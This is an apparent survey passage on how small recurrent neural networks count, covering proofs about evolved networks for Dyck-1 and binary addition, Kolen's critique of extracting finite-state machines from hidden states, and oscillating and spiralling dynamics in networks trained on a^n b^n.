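Dyck-1, the language of balanced brackets of one kind, also needs a single counter. When o brackets are open, the counter in the evolved network holds 1 − o. (Lan and colleagues write in their proof that each opening bracket adds 1, but a counter holding 1 − o has to fall by 1 at each opening bracket.) The output for an opening bracket is always 1/2. The output for the end of the string is 1 − o, which is positive only when every bracket is closed. The output for a closing bracket is (2 + o)/3, rounded down.

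When no bracket is open, 2/3 rounds down to 0, so a closing bracket has a probability of exactly 0. When at least one is open, the end of the string has a probability of exactly 0. These two statements are the whole theorem, and it is weaker than the theorems for the other languages, because the remaining probabilities are wrong. In the strings Lan and colleagues generated, an opening bracket has a probability of 0.3 at every depth. In the network, its probability falls as the brackets nest more deeply:

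| Open brackets | Output for opening | Output for closing | Output for end | P(opening) | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 57% |
| 1 to 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 or less | 1/3 | 39% |
| 4 to 6 | 1/2 | 2 | 0 or less | 1/5 | 3% |
| 7 to 9 | 1/2 | 3 | 0 or less | 1/7 | 0.2% |

Lan and colleagues noticed the fall and described it with the smooth formula 3/(7 + 2o), which leaves out the rounding. With the rounding, the probability stays at 1/3 down to a depth of three and then drops to 1/5. They add that deep nesting is very rare, and the last column, which follows from the probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, shows that only about one step in thirty has four or more open brackets.

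The fault occurs because a count affects an output that should depend only on whether anything is open. It barely changes the test score. Using 1/3 instead of 0.3 at shallow depths raises the score by about 0.0035 bits per symbol, and the fall at greater depths adds another 0.0016. Together they account for the published gap between the network's 0.887 and the optimum of 0.882, but the gap alone does not show that the network gets worse with depth.

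Removing the fault would also have barely changed the training score. Across 500 training strings, the fall with depth adds about 2 bits to the score. Replacing the rounding with a step function would remove the fall, but it would also lengthen the network's description by about 2 bits under the coding scheme, because the step function takes 4 bits more than the rounding and a weight of −1 takes 2 bits fewer than −1/3.

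A later search found a network without the fault. Abudy and colleagues count a network as correct only if its whole probability distribution matches the true one. They found their Dyck-1 network, which takes 113 bits, with a genetic search that used the same kind of score. In their strings, a new bracket opens with probability 1/3 instead of 0.3, so about 6 percent of steps have four or more open brackets, and an error at those depths worsens the score more. The network's score was within 0.1 percent of the optimum, both on the training strings and on all strings of up to ten brackets.

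### A carry without a self-loop

Lan and colleagues also evolved a network that adds two binary numbers. At each step it reads one digit of each number, starting with the lowest, and outputs the matching digit of the sum. They trained it on all 400 pairs of numbers up to 20. It then made no mistakes on a test of 62,500 pairs of larger numbers, while the best conventional network scored 79.4 percent.

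The network has two hidden units, and three equations describe it completely:

- unit 4 = first digit + second digit + the previous value of unit 3
- unit 3 = unit 4 divided by 2, rounded down
- output = unit 4 − 2 × unit 3

In binary, 3 is 011 and 6 is 110. With a final pair of zeros to make room for the last carry, the addition goes like this:

| Step | Digit of 3 | Digit of 6 | Carry coming in | Unit 4 | Unit 3 (carry going out) | Output |
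|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The output, read from the last step to the first, is 1001, which is 9. The proof is again by induction. The carry is 0 at the first step, because recurrent connections deliver 0 when there is no previous step. If the incoming carry is correct, unit 4 holds the correct total for that position, a number from 0 to 3. Halving the total and rounding down gives the next carry, and subtracting twice that carry from the total gives the digit.

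Unit 3 is a memory unit without a self-loop. Its value goes to unit 4 at the next step and from there back to unit 3. The stack network that Lan and colleagues designed by hand for Dyck-2 also has a memory unit whose recurrent connection leads to another unit. A search for self-loops alone would miss both of these memory units.

A self-loop does not prove that a unit is a counter, either. The carry unit in an adder could add half of each digit to half of its own previous value and round the total down. It would then have a self-loop with a weight of 1/2, but it would hold a carry. Counters in the evolved networks do add a fixed step to their own previous value, so a self-loop is a good place to start looking, but the weight and the activation function determine what the unit does.

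One can also use the equations to predict how a modified network would behave. Lan and colleagues point out that the network could add three or more numbers if each extra number had its own input to unit 4. With three numbers, unit 4 can reach 5 and the carry can reach 2, but halving unit 4's value and rounding down still gives the right carry, and the output is still 0 or 1.

### What the proofs cover

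The table gives the six theorems, with the largest error that follows from the published unit values.

| Theorem | Task | Hidden units | Stated result | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | a^n b^n | 1 | all probabilities right to within 10^-6 | 3 × 10^-7 |
| 4.2 | a^n b^n c^n | 2 | all probabilities right to within 10^-6 | 5 × 10^-7 |
| 4.3 | a^n b^2n | 1 | all probabilities right to within 10^-6 | no separate values published |
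| 4.4 | a^n b^m c^(n+m) | 1 | within 0.2, and within 10^-4 where the right value is 0 or 1 | 0.012 and 0.005 |
| 4.5 | Dyck-1 | 1 | no closing bracket when all are closed, no end while one is open | 0 for these symbols |
| 4.6 | binary addition | 2 | every digit of every sum is right | 0 |

The first four theorems are about strings in the language. They establish how the network treats the first wrong symbol of an illegal string, but not what it predicts afterwards. Given the string abab, the a^n b^n network assigns probability 0 to the second a, but then counts it like any other a, assigns probability 0.3 to the b after it, and finally predicts the end of the string. This is harmless for a language model, since the whole string already has probability 0.

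All the proofs assume exact arithmetic, and the networks differ in how much they depend on it. Rounding errors build up only in values that are fed back through a recurrent loop. Binary represents whole numbers and halves exactly, so the counters that move in such steps stay exact until the count is too large for the number format. The adder never stores a value above 3, so its proof also holds on an ordinary computer, however long the numbers being added are.

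The a^n b^n c^n network is more sensitive to rounding, because unit 9 moves in thirds, which a computer cannot store exactly. Just before the last c, the output for the end should be exactly 0, and it only has to stay below the output for c, a constant 3 × 10^-7. If rounding pushes it above that constant, the network ends the string one c too early. In 32-bit arithmetic this could happen well before n = 100, where unit 9 goes down to −67 and the gap between neighbouring numbers is already 25 times the constant. In 64-bit arithmetic, the accumulated error at n = 1,000 is still hundreds of times too small to matter.

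In their 2023 benchmark, Lan and colleagues argue that limited precision cannot explain why networks fail at counts in the low hundreds, since even 16-bit numbers can hold larger values. This argument holds for a counter that moves in whole-number steps, but not for one that moves in thirds. The coding scheme does not penalize such steps, because it encodes both 1/3 and 3 in 9 bits. Abudy and colleagues defend this feature, arguing that a fraction like 1/10 is intuitively simple even though it has no exact binary form.

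Discrete parts, such as step functions, make the proofs exact in a different way. In the a^n b^n network, the step function turns every positive count into an output of 1. If the output for b were the count itself, the network would still correctly predict every b after the first and the end of the string. But the probability of a first b, which should always be 0.3, would rise from 0.3 after one a to 0.46 after two and 0.81 after ten. The network therefore needs the step function, or something like it, to get the probabilities right, though not to count.

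The 2023 benchmark includes a network of this kind. Lan and colleagues allowed only linear, ReLU and tanh functions and used 100 training strings. The search again found an a^n b^n network with one hidden unit, a ReLU with a self-loop that serves as the counter. It predicted every fully determined symbol correctly up to n = 35,000, where they stopped because longer strings took too long to run. They offered no proof, and the test checked only whether the right symbol had the highest probability at those steps, so it would not have detected wrong probabilities at steps where either a or b could come next.

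Smooth functions can also come very close to the right probabilities. A version of the a^n b^n network that Abudy and colleagues built from only differentiable functions encoded their 500 training strings in 1,532.33 bits, compared with 1,531.77 for the original. A proof about such a network has to account for small errors at every step, which a step function or an exact zero would remove.

Rounding can even help a counter built from smooth activation functions. In 2024, Lan and colleagues built by hand an LSTM that counts a's and b's, and they set its gates to σ(127) to preserve the count. In exact arithmetic, σ(127) is about 7 × 10^-56 below 1, so the count would shrink by that fraction at every step. A computer rounds σ(127) to exactly 1, so the count does not shrink.

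## The case that symbolic descriptions are artefacts of measurement

The proofs for the evolved networks start from the weights. In the early 1990s, researchers who trained recurrent networks by gradient descent usually started instead from recordings of the hidden state, made while a network read strings, and built a finite-state machine from these recordings. Kolen objected that the machine's structure may come from how the researcher measures the network rather than from the network itself.

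### Extracting a finite-state machine

Extraction methods differ in detail, but most follow the same steps. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, spell out a common version, which they use as a baseline for their own method:

1. Run the network on many strings. After every symbol, record the hidden state and whether the string so far is in the language.
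2. Sort the hidden states into clusters of nearby points. Merrill and Tsilivis used k-means, an algorithm that divides points among a chosen number of centres, and they chose 20.
3. Make each cluster a state. The state accepts if most of its points came from strings in the language.
4. For each state and symbol, look up where the network went next from the points in that cluster, and record the most common destination.
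5. Minimize the machine by merging states that no further input could tell apart.

An older method of extracting a state machine from a network divides the range of every hidden unit into equal intervals and treats all hidden states in the same combination of intervals, or box, as one state. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav tried it with two intervals per unit in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017). Their smallest networks had 2^50 boxes, and the extracted machines often had more than 60,000 states, although ten states were enough for each language.

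The vote in step 4 can make the machine look deterministic even though the recordings were not. If 60 of the 100 points in a cluster lead to one state and 40 to another, the machine includes only the transition to the first.

### Small differences that grow

In automata theory, two situations are the same state only if every possible continuation leads to the same outputs. Kolen argued that clustering does not follow this definition, because it groups hidden states by how close they are now and not by what would follow from them. In some dynamical systems, points that are very close together have quite different futures.

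One of Kolen's examples is a rule for a single number between 0 and 1: double it and drop any whole part. The observer sees only whether the number is in the lowest third (A), the middle third (B) or the top third (C). Two starting values 0.01 apart then develop like this:

| Step | First number | Region | Second number | Region | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | A | 0.11 | A | 0.01 |
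| 1 | 0.20 | A | 0.22 | A | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.40 | B | 0.44 | B | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.80 | C | 0.88 | C | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.60 | B | 0.76 | C | 0.16 |

Someone who recorded both runs would conclude that C leads sometimes to B and sometimes to C, apparently at random, even though the rule is deterministic. Smaller regions only delay the split. The gap between two numbers doubles at every step, so starting them a thousand times closer keeps them together for only about ten more steps.

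Kolen showed the same effect in a recurrent network with three tanh units and no input. Its output is A if the first unit is below zero and B otherwise. Kolen started it from a thousand points within a radius of 0.01. After one step, all gave B. Their outputs first differed at step seven, and by step fifty the points had spread over the whole region the network visits. An extraction method would have put all thousand starting points in one state.

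This proves that a recurrent network can behave this way, but Kolen chose the weights, so it is not evidence that training leads to such behaviour. In *Discrete Recurrent Neural Networks for Grammatical Inference*, Zeng, Goodman and Smyth found the opposite kind of instability in trained networks. Their networks formed clear clusters on strings of about the training length, but the clusters became indistinguishable on much longer strings. In their earlier experiments, 14 of 15 trained networks were unstable on long strings. A machine extracted from short strings would have misdescribed those networks too, though not because of chaos.

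### One system, several machines

Kolen's other argument concerns a dot on a spinning wheel. An observer notes at regular intervals whether the dot is in the right half (r) or the left half (l). If the dot starts at 5 degrees and turns 50 degrees between observations, the record begins rrrrllllrrrllll. If the observer instead divides the circle into three equal parts (r, c and l), the record of the same motion begins rrrcclllrrcclll.

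At any speed, neighbouring runs differ in length by at most one. If the observer uses two regions, pooling the records of many dots with different speeds gives a language close to a^n b^n, for which a stack is enough. With three regions the language is close to a^n b^n c^n, for which a stack is not enough, so the same wheel seems to need a more powerful kind of machine. In *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, Kolen and Pollack, the latter one of the builders of GNARL, had concluded more generally that neither the number of states nor the complexity class is an objective property of a physical system.

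The example is limited evidence about language networks. No single dot produces the whole language. At 50 degrees per observation the record repeats after 36 observations, so a machine with 36 states can generate it under either division, and the unbounded language comes only from pooling many dots. The task also fixes a language network's output alphabet, so an observer can't add a third region to it. But extraction still leaves the observer free to choose how to divide up the hidden state.

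Step 5 can also mislead, even if the machine is right about behaviour. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extracted machines from recurrent networks that play Atari games. One machine for Pong had 383 states, and the next state never depended on the screen, so the network was playing a fixed sequence of moves. Minimization reduced this machine to three states without changing the score, but in all three the next state depended on the screen. Earlier work had taken the minimal Pong machine as a sign that the network reacts to the screen and needs no memory, which is nearly the opposite of playing a fixed sequence. Both readings fit the network's behaviour because the game was deterministic, so the same screens always came in the same order.

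Clusters can appear even in an untrained network. Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, gave a network with two hidden units random weights and ran it on strings from the Reber grammar, a small artificial grammar from psychology. The hidden states clustered according to the last two symbols. Those two symbols also determine the grammar's state, so the network appeared to have learned the grammar.

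Clusters can form without training because each symbol shrinks the space of hidden states and moves it. Suppose that the symbol *a* halves a number between 0 and 1, and that *b* halves it and then adds 1/2. Every string ending in *a* leaves the number in the lower half, every string ending in *b* leaves it in the upper half, and every string ending in *ab* leaves it in the third quarter. Training still has to arrange the clusters so that the output units can use them, but finding clusters is not evidence of learning. Nor is it evidence of counting, because the state of a network of this kind depends strongly on recent symbols and hardly at all on earlier ones.

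### Making the states discrete

One response was to change the networks. Zeng and colleagues rounded every hidden value to 0.2 or 0.8 before the network used it at the next step. When they added the rounding only after training, the network misclassified some of its own training strings, because its hidden values had not clustered where the rounding put them. So they also rounded during training. Rounding is a step function, which has no useful slope for gradient descent, so they used the slope of a smooth sigmoid instead.

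The hidden states of such a network are isolated points, so nobody has to draw boundaries around them. The seven Tomita languages are a standard test set, all recognizable by finite-state machines, and one of them consists of all strings without 000. On this language, a network with four hidden units could have had 2^4 = 16 states. It used six, which minimization reduced to the correct four.

Kolen criticised this approach, arguing that good algorithms for learning finite-state machines already existed and that the network's states cluster only because the step function forces them to. The second objection is fair if the question is how networks behave without a step function, but it does not make the extracted machine an inaccurate description of the network it came from.

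Rounding cannot produce a counter, however, because a fixed number of two-valued units has a fixed number of states. For a^n b^n, Zeng and colleagues attached an external stack to the network, which learned when to push and pop. When training included hints about which strings could no longer become legal, eight of ten runs generalized to strings of every length. The height of the stack was the count, so the designers had supplied the unbounded memory and the network only had to learn to use it.

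Das and Mozer, in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, let the clusters form during training instead of fixing their positions. They assumed that a task needs a finite set of true states, and that an observed hidden state h is one of these plus some noise from inaccurate weights. At each step the network replaces h with an average of the cluster centres c_i, weighted by their probabilities:

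ĥ = Σ c_i · P(state i | h)

As the training error shrinks, the assumed noise shrinks with it, until a single centre has all the weight and the hidden state is discrete. On the Tomita languages, networks trained this way made fewer errors on 3,000 new strings than networks with no clustering, with fixed rounding, or with clustering added after training. But a^n b^n violates the method's starting assumption. A network with 50 centres can distinguish at most 50 situations, and a penalty in the training objective tends to remove centres that the training strings do not require.

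Noise can have a similar effect without any clustering. Casey (1996) showed in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks* that a network that robustly performs a finite-state computation must keep its states in separate regions of the hidden-state space. These regions exist in the network regardless of who observes it. The same requirement limits how many counts a unit can hold. A tanh unit has a range of width 2, so if each count needs a region 0.01 wide to be safe from noise, the unit has room for only 200 counts.

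In *Separation of Memory and Processing in Dual Recurrent Neural Networks*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) added noise to each unit's recurrent input in proportion to the unit's activity, and penalised the weights. After training, most units were silent and the rest were always at −1 or +1. They then compared two designs. An ordinary Elman network becomes a Moore machine, whose output depends only on the state. If the output layer also receives the current input, the network becomes a Mealy machine, whose output depends on both the state and the current symbol. Mealy machines often need fewer states.

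When adding decimal numbers, the Elman network used ten active units, and only the one that held the carry had a clear meaning. The Mealy design used two recurrent units, both concerned with the carry, in every number base the researchers tried. This supports the idea that a network is easier to read if its memory holds only what it needs later. Lan and colleagues' evolved a^n b^n network is organised like the Mealy design, since its outputs depend on the current symbol and the counter.

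The carry has only two values, though, so addition does not test unbounded memory. Oliva and Lago-Fernández's arithmetic expressions did not test it either, since they had brackets nested at most five deep. The machine published for those expressions also depended on the researchers' choice, as observers, to leave out every transition with a probability below 0.001. They noted that these transitions caused the network's few errors, so the published machine is more accurate than the network it describes.

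### Testing states by what follows them

Weiss and colleagues kept ordinary GRUs and LSTMs and changed the extraction method. They used Angluin's L* algorithm, which builds a finite-state machine from the answers to two kinds of question. One is whether a particular string is in the language, which they answered by running the network. The other is whether a proposed machine is correct and, if not, on which string it fails.

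Nobody can answer the second question directly, so they compared the proposed machine with a very coarse division of the hidden states. Whenever the two disagreed about a string, they ran the network on it. If the proposed machine was wrong, they gave the string to L* as a counterexample. If the division was wrong, they split one of its regions. The resulting machine's states are therefore based on strings that the network treats differently, which is close to the definition of a state that Kolen had demanded.

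The method found the correct machine for all seven Tomita languages in under two seconds each. On 54 networks trained on random finite-state languages, it recovered exactly the intended language 36 times. It also showed that some networks had not learned their language. One LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses scored 100 percent on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but it accepted 25.net as an address.

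On balanced brackets with letters mixed in, each counterexample led L* to add one more level of nesting to the automaton it extracted. With a GRU trained on brackets nested up to 11 deep, L* reached depth 8 before it found an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted. K-means reached only about depth 3. Someone watching the automaton grow one level at a time may well suspect that the network contains a counter, but L* can never return one.

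The same would happen with a^n b^n. For n up to k, the smallest machine has 2k + 2 states: one for each number of a's from 0 to k, one for each number of b's still due from 0 to k − 1, and one for rejected strings. That makes 202 states for n up to 100, compared with three for the counter machine. This follows from the Myhill–Nerode theorem. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) sets out the theorem, which puts two strings in the same class if adding the same ending to both always gives the same result, accepted or rejected. The smallest machine has one state for each class, and in a^n b^n every further a starts a new class.

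Even for finite-state languages, Weiss and colleagues could not guarantee that the final machine matches the network on all strings. The comparison ends when the machine agrees with the division of the network's state space, and both may be wrong about the network in the same way.

Merrill and Tsilivis's method starts from a tree with a separate state for every prefix of every sample string. It then merges two states if the network classifies both the same way and their hidden states point in nearly the same direction (the cosine of the angle between them is above 1 − κ). With 300 sample strings, the method produced the correct machine for six of the seven Tomita languages in every run, and for the seventh in three runs out of five.

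The choice of κ matters, as Kolen would have expected. On the language of repeated ab's, κ = 0.5 gave a machine that accepts only the empty string, while κ = 0.01 gave a correct but unnecessarily large machine, which minimization reduced to the right two states. There is a principled way to choose κ when all the tanh units are near −1 or 1, so that the hidden states lie near the corners of a cube. Merrill and Tsilivis prove a bound for this case, which implies that with 100 units, κ = 0.01 never merges two different corners as long as each hidden state, scaled to length 1, is within about 0.029 of its corner. They did not check this condition in their experiments, but they found that the tree merged into fewer states when training continued after the network had reached 100 percent accuracy. This is some evidence that training itself makes hidden states more discrete.

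They leave counters to later work, which would first need a different measure of closeness. In the evolved a^n b^n network the hidden state is a single number, and all positive numbers point in the same direction. After aa, aaa and aab, the counter holds 2, 3 and 1. None of these strings is in the language, so the method would merge all three states and lose the count.

### Discrete outputs from continuous motion

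Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, give Kolen's worry a more realistic setting than three units with chosen weights. They trained recurrent networks with 50 to 200 ReLU units to imitate hidden Markov models, in which a system moves at random among a few hidden states and each state produces symbols with its own probabilities. The networks received random noise at every step as their source of randomness, and their outputs closely matched the statistics of the models.

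When the researchers switched off the noise, the network always settled at the same point, although one might expect it to have a separate resting point for each state of the model. With the noise on, its hidden state moved around a loop. It lingered in a slow region until the noise pushed it past a threshold, then moved quickly and almost predictably to the next slow region.

In models where the states form a chain, increasing the number of states from two to five did not increase the number of slow regions in the networks. The networks produced the finer gradations by how their output weights lined up with the loop. Someone with only the outputs could fit a five-state model to them, but its five states would not correspond to five regions in the network. In models where the states formed a ring, or where any state could follow any other, the networks did develop more loops, so their inner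 structure partly followed the model's.

After describing the motion, the researchers found two groups of three units that started the jumps, one group for each direction. When they silenced these units, the network stayed in its slow region. When they doubled the units' activity, the network overshot. The same changes to unrelated units left the switching intact. These results are causal evidence that parts of this network have definite jobs. They support a threshold mechanism driven by noise, which a list of discrete states would have left out.

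### Whether the objection reaches evolved networks

Kolen's argument about small differences does not apply to the evolved a^n b^n counter, because its self-loop has a weight of 1. If two runs differ by 0.01 after the start marker, they still differ by 0.01 after a thousand a's, whereas the gap would grow in Kolen's network and vanish in Zeng and colleagues' unstable ones. But nothing corrects an error. A counter that was 0.01 too high would still be above 0 after the last b, and the network would predict one b too many. Zeng and colleagues' rounding would remove such an error, but the evolved counter avoids it only by changing in whole numbers.

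The argument about measurement applies to evolved networks if the only evidence is their output. A finite-state machine with 46 states could make the same predictions as the counter on training strings that stop at n = 22, so no test on those strings could distinguish the two.

A symbolic description can be derived from the weights without the observer dividing up the hidden state. The only division that matters is whether the counter is above 0, and a step function inside the network makes it. The derivation also meets Kolen's definition of a state. The next count and the next output depend only on the current count and the next symbol read, so any two input prefixes that leave the same count produce the same outputs under every continuation. Here this follows from the equations, whereas extraction relies on guessing it from nearby points. The machine has one state for every possible count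 (apart from the outputs at the current step, which also depend on the last symbol), so it is not finite and the Myhill–Nerode theorem is no obstacle.

The designers' choices made a readable counter possible but did not dictate one. One could still object that the designers put the discreteness in, since Lan and colleagues made the step function available. But their coding scheme penalised that function, and their later search produced a counter without it.

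An observer still has to make some decisions. The proof establishes what a unit does, but a person has to name it, and the name can easily be too simple, as with the second counter in the a^n b^n c^n network. The proof is also about equations, while Kolen and Pollack were writing about physical systems. On a real computer, someone has to decide which voltages count as 1 and which as 0. The chip's designers made that decision long before anyone ran the network, and every other program depends on it too.

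Kolen regarded automata as a special kind of dynamical system, with discrete steps and states. On that view, the dynamical and symbolic descriptions of the evolved counter are compatible. The rule "add 1 for each a and subtract 1 for each b" completely describes how the unit's state changes, and it can also be written as two lines of a program.

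## The case that networks count by dynamics, without a counter unit

Small sigmoid networks trained by gradient descent are harder to describe as programs than the evolved a^n b^n counter, because none of their units increases by a fixed amount for each a. Yet some can handle a^n b^n strings longer than those they were trained on. Their hidden state moves towards one point during the a's and away from another during the b's, so they store the count as a distance.

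### Oscillation in place of a counter

In *Learning to count without a counter*, Wiles and Elman (1995) trained 20 networks, each with two hidden units, to predict the next symbol in a stream of a^n b^n strings. n ranged from 1 to 11, and most strings were short. They used backpropagation through time, a form of gradient descent that traces errors back over several earlier steps. The values of both hidden units swung up and down, although Wiles and Elman had expected at least one unit to become a counter, with a value that changed steadily in one direction as the a's came in.

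After a million training symbols, nine networks handled strings up to n = 7 and one reached n = 11. After two million, four reached n = 12 and one reached n = 18. After three million, no network got past n = 11, and many had reverted to predicting the symbol they had just read. Wiles and Elman analysed the network that had reached n = 18, though their discussion puts its limit at 21. They adjusted its recurrent weights slightly by hand, which extended its limit to n = 85.

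In this network, each hidden unit is active for only one of the two symbols. During the a's, the first unit moves above and below a fixed value in ever smaller swings. The first b shuts this unit off and starts the second one, whose swings begin small and grow. When a swing is large enough, the output changes from b to a, which marks the start of the next string. After more a's, the second unit's swings start smaller, so they take more b's to grow large enough. Wiles and Elman compare the process to winding up a spring and letting it unwind.

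### Fixed points and matching rates

A fixed point is a hidden state that stays the same for as long as the input does. If the state is a small distance e from a fixed point, one step changes that distance to about λe. The number λ is an eigenvalue, and here it acts as a rate of shrinking or growth. For a single sigmoid unit with fixed point x* and self-loop weight u,

λ = u · x*(1 − x*)

because x*(1 − x*) is the slope of the sigmoid at that point. If λ lies between −1 and 1, the distance shrinks and the point attracts. If λ lies outside that range, the distance grows and the point repels. A negative λ also moves the state to the other side of the point at every step, which produces the oscillation. The slope of a sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, so a unit on its own needs a self-loop weight above 4 or below −4 to repel.

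A network with two hidden units has two eigenvalues, each with its own direction in hidden-state space, called an eigenvector. A point that attracts states along one direction and repels them along the other is a saddle point.

Suppose that each a multiplies the distance by λ_a and each b multiplies it by λ_b. After n of each, a starting distance e has become

(λ_a · λ_b)^n · e

The output changes at the same threshold for every string, so the final distance must not depend on n. The product λ_a · λ_b must therefore be 1, which makes the rate of growth the inverse of the rate of shrinking.

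Rodriguez and Wiles, in *Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive Counting*, give an example with one number z and rates of 0.5 and 2. Each a changes z to 0.5z + 0.5, and each b changes it to 2z − 1. (They print the second rule with 0.5 in place of 1, but the values they list require 1.) Both rules have their fixed point at z = 1. On aaabbb, z goes through these values:

| Symbol read | z | Distance from 1 |
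|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 1 |
| a | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| a | 0.75 | 1/4 |
| a | 0.875 | 1/8 |
| b | 0.75 | 1/4 |
| b | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| b | 0 | 1 |

After n a's the distance is 2^−n, and n b's bring the distance back to 1. In exact arithmetic this works for every n, but each additional a needs one more binary digit. In 32-bit floating-point numbers, the closest number below 1 is 1 − 2^−24. The 25th a would take z to 1 − 2^−25, which rounds to 1. Since 1 is the fixed point of both rules, no number of b's can then move z away from it, and the network never detects the end of the string. In 64-bit numbers the same thing happens at the 54th a. A counter that adds 1 at a time can reach 16,777,216 in 32-bit numbers.

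Noise can end the count even sooner. Here each b doubles any error in the stored value, so ten b's turn an error of 0.001 into about 1, the whole range of z, whereas an additive counter would still be off by only 0.001. With rates closer to 1, such as 0.7 and its inverse, the same error grows only to about 0.035. Wiles and colleagues therefore treat precision, rather than memory, as the resource that limits such networks. They add that noise makes mistakes gradually more likely as strings get longer, whereas a computer fails abruptly when it runs out of memory.

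### Rates in trained networks

*Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995), a technical report from the University of California, San Diego, gives the rates for four trained networks, each with two hidden units. The last column of the table shows the product of each network's rates.

| Longest n handled | Rate during a's | Rate during b's | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.242 | 1.29 | 0.31 |
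| 8 | 0.408 | 0.832 | 0.34 |
| 16 | −0.710 | −1.455 | 1.03 |
| 25 | −0.637 | −1.536 | 0.98 |

The two networks with positive rates move steadily in one direction during the a's, much as Wiles and Elman had expected a counter to do. But their steps during the b's do not match those during the a's, and neither network handles all its training strings. The two oscillating networks have products close to 1 and handle strings well beyond n = 11.

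A product close to 1 still lets the error build up. In the third network, the final distance at n = 16 is 1.032^16, or about 1.7, times what exactly matched rates would give. In the fourth, the final distance at n = 25 is too small by about the same factor. The calculation uses only the rates close to the fixed points and covers only two networks, but it suggests that imperfect matching, not the number format, limited how far both networks could count.

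Oscillation also explains how the networks could tolerate an error of a factor of 1.7, more than one b's worth of growth, without ending the string a step too early or too late. The second-last b leaves the state on the far side of the fixed point, away from the threshold, so the threshold only has to separate the last b from the third-last. The state's distances from the fixed point after those two b's differ by a factor of more than 2. With positive rates, all the b's leave the state on the same side, so the threshold has less room.

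Besides matched rates, counting requires the first b to move the state from near one fixed point to near the other without losing the stored distance. The network can do this if the attracting point for the a's lies on the line along which the saddle point for the b's attracts. The state then moves quickly toward the saddle point along that line, while the small distance in the other direction remains and begins to grow. Rodriguez et al. (1999), in *A recurrent neural network that learns to count*, derived both conditions from two oscillating networks. Bodén and Blair (2001), in *Learning the dynamics of embedded clauses*, checked them on 60 more networks of a somewhat different design. The average rates were −0.68 and −1.42, with an average product of 0.96, and the second condition held to two decimal places.

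These conditions also explain why Wiles and Elman's networks lost what they had learned. A rate just short of −1 shrinks the distance slowly and leaves room for many counts, but at −1 an attracting point becomes a repelling one. The network needs one unit just short of −1 during the a's and another just past −1 during the b's, so a small change in the weights can reverse what a unit does. Bodén, Wiles and colleagues found in *Learning to predict a context-free language* that the error gradient near −1 is steep and irregular, which makes gradient descent take large steps in the wrong place. All of the about 200 successful networks they examined oscillated.

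A linear counter unit with a self-loop of 1 sits exactly on the corresponding border at +1, where distances neither shrink nor grow.

### Spirals

Bodén and Blair's networks had two state units and were second-order, meaning they multiplied the current input by the previous state. This let a's and b's change the state in entirely different ways. About 150 of 1,200 networks learned the task for n up to 10. Of these, around 80 percent oscillated, 5 percent moved steadily in one direction, and 15 percent used a new solution that Bodén and Blair call entangled spiralling.

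In a spiral, each a rotates the state around a fixed point and brings it slightly closer. Each b rotates it back by nearly the same angle and pushes it outwards. The eigenvalues are complex numbers whose angle gives the rotation and whose size gives the rate of movement towards or away from the fixed point. By the published averages, each symbol turns the state by about 60 degrees, so six a's take it once around. The angle alone therefore gives the count modulo six, and the distance is needed only to distinguish one full turn from the next. Oscillation works the same way, with half-turns.

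The average sizes are 0.97 for the a's and 1.27 for the b's, which are not inverses. Bodén and Blair do not require inverse rates for this solution. The outward motion also slows as it nears a closed curve around the fixed point, so the rates near the centre do not describe the whole path. After further training on strings with n up to 10, the spiral networks reached n = 12.6 on average and 19 at best, compared with 18.9 and 29 for the oscillating networks.

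Like an ordinary counter, a spiral network is nevertheless in nearly the same state after aa and after aaaabb, both of which leave two b's due. An oscillating network represents the same count in one part of its state space during the a's and in another during the b's.

This difference is largely due to the networks' design. In Wiles and Elman's networks, the output units receive input only from the hidden state, so that state has to encode both whether the last symbol was an a or a b and how many b's remain. In Bodén and Blair's networks, the output also depends on the current symbol, as it does in Lan and colleagues' evolved a^n b^n network, so a single region can hold the count throughout.

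Oscillating networks did better than spiral networks on balanced brackets, even though the count goes up and down repeatedly, which might be expected to favor spirals. Bodén and Blair trained 20 networks of each kind further on such strings, with a as the opening bracket and b as the closing one. Six oscillating networks and five spiral networks passed a first test of 20 strings. On another 100 strings, the oscillating networks averaged 78 correct and the spiral networks 52. None of 300 networks that started from random weights learned the language.

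### Storing one count while making another

Rodriguez and Wiles tested whether such a network can keep one count while making another. Their strings have the form a^n b^m B^m A^n, as in aaabbBBAAA, so the network must retain the number of a's while it matches the b's with the B's. They first worked out by hand how a program-like network could do this. Four units each count one kind of symbol, and a fifth stores the final count of a's until the A's begin.

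Their best trained network had five hidden units, but none of them stored the number of a's. Two of the units counted the b's, and the number of a's slightly shifted the path these two units followed. After the last B, the state therefore landed in a slightly different place for each n. These places lay on a path towards a fixed point, and the A's then moved the state away from that point at a matching rate.

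This network made 28 errors on its 68 training strings, so the storage was unreliable. But it was correct on a string of nine a's, nine b's, nine B's and nine A's, which is 12 symbols longer than any training string. No training string with nine a's had more than three b's.

Rodríguez (2001), in *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting*, extended the work to a range of tasks. In one case the network kept the count in something like an explicit store, while in others it encoded the information in small, context-dependent shifts of its path. A network trained this way may therefore have a recognizable memory unit or may not, and one can tell which only by analyzing that network.

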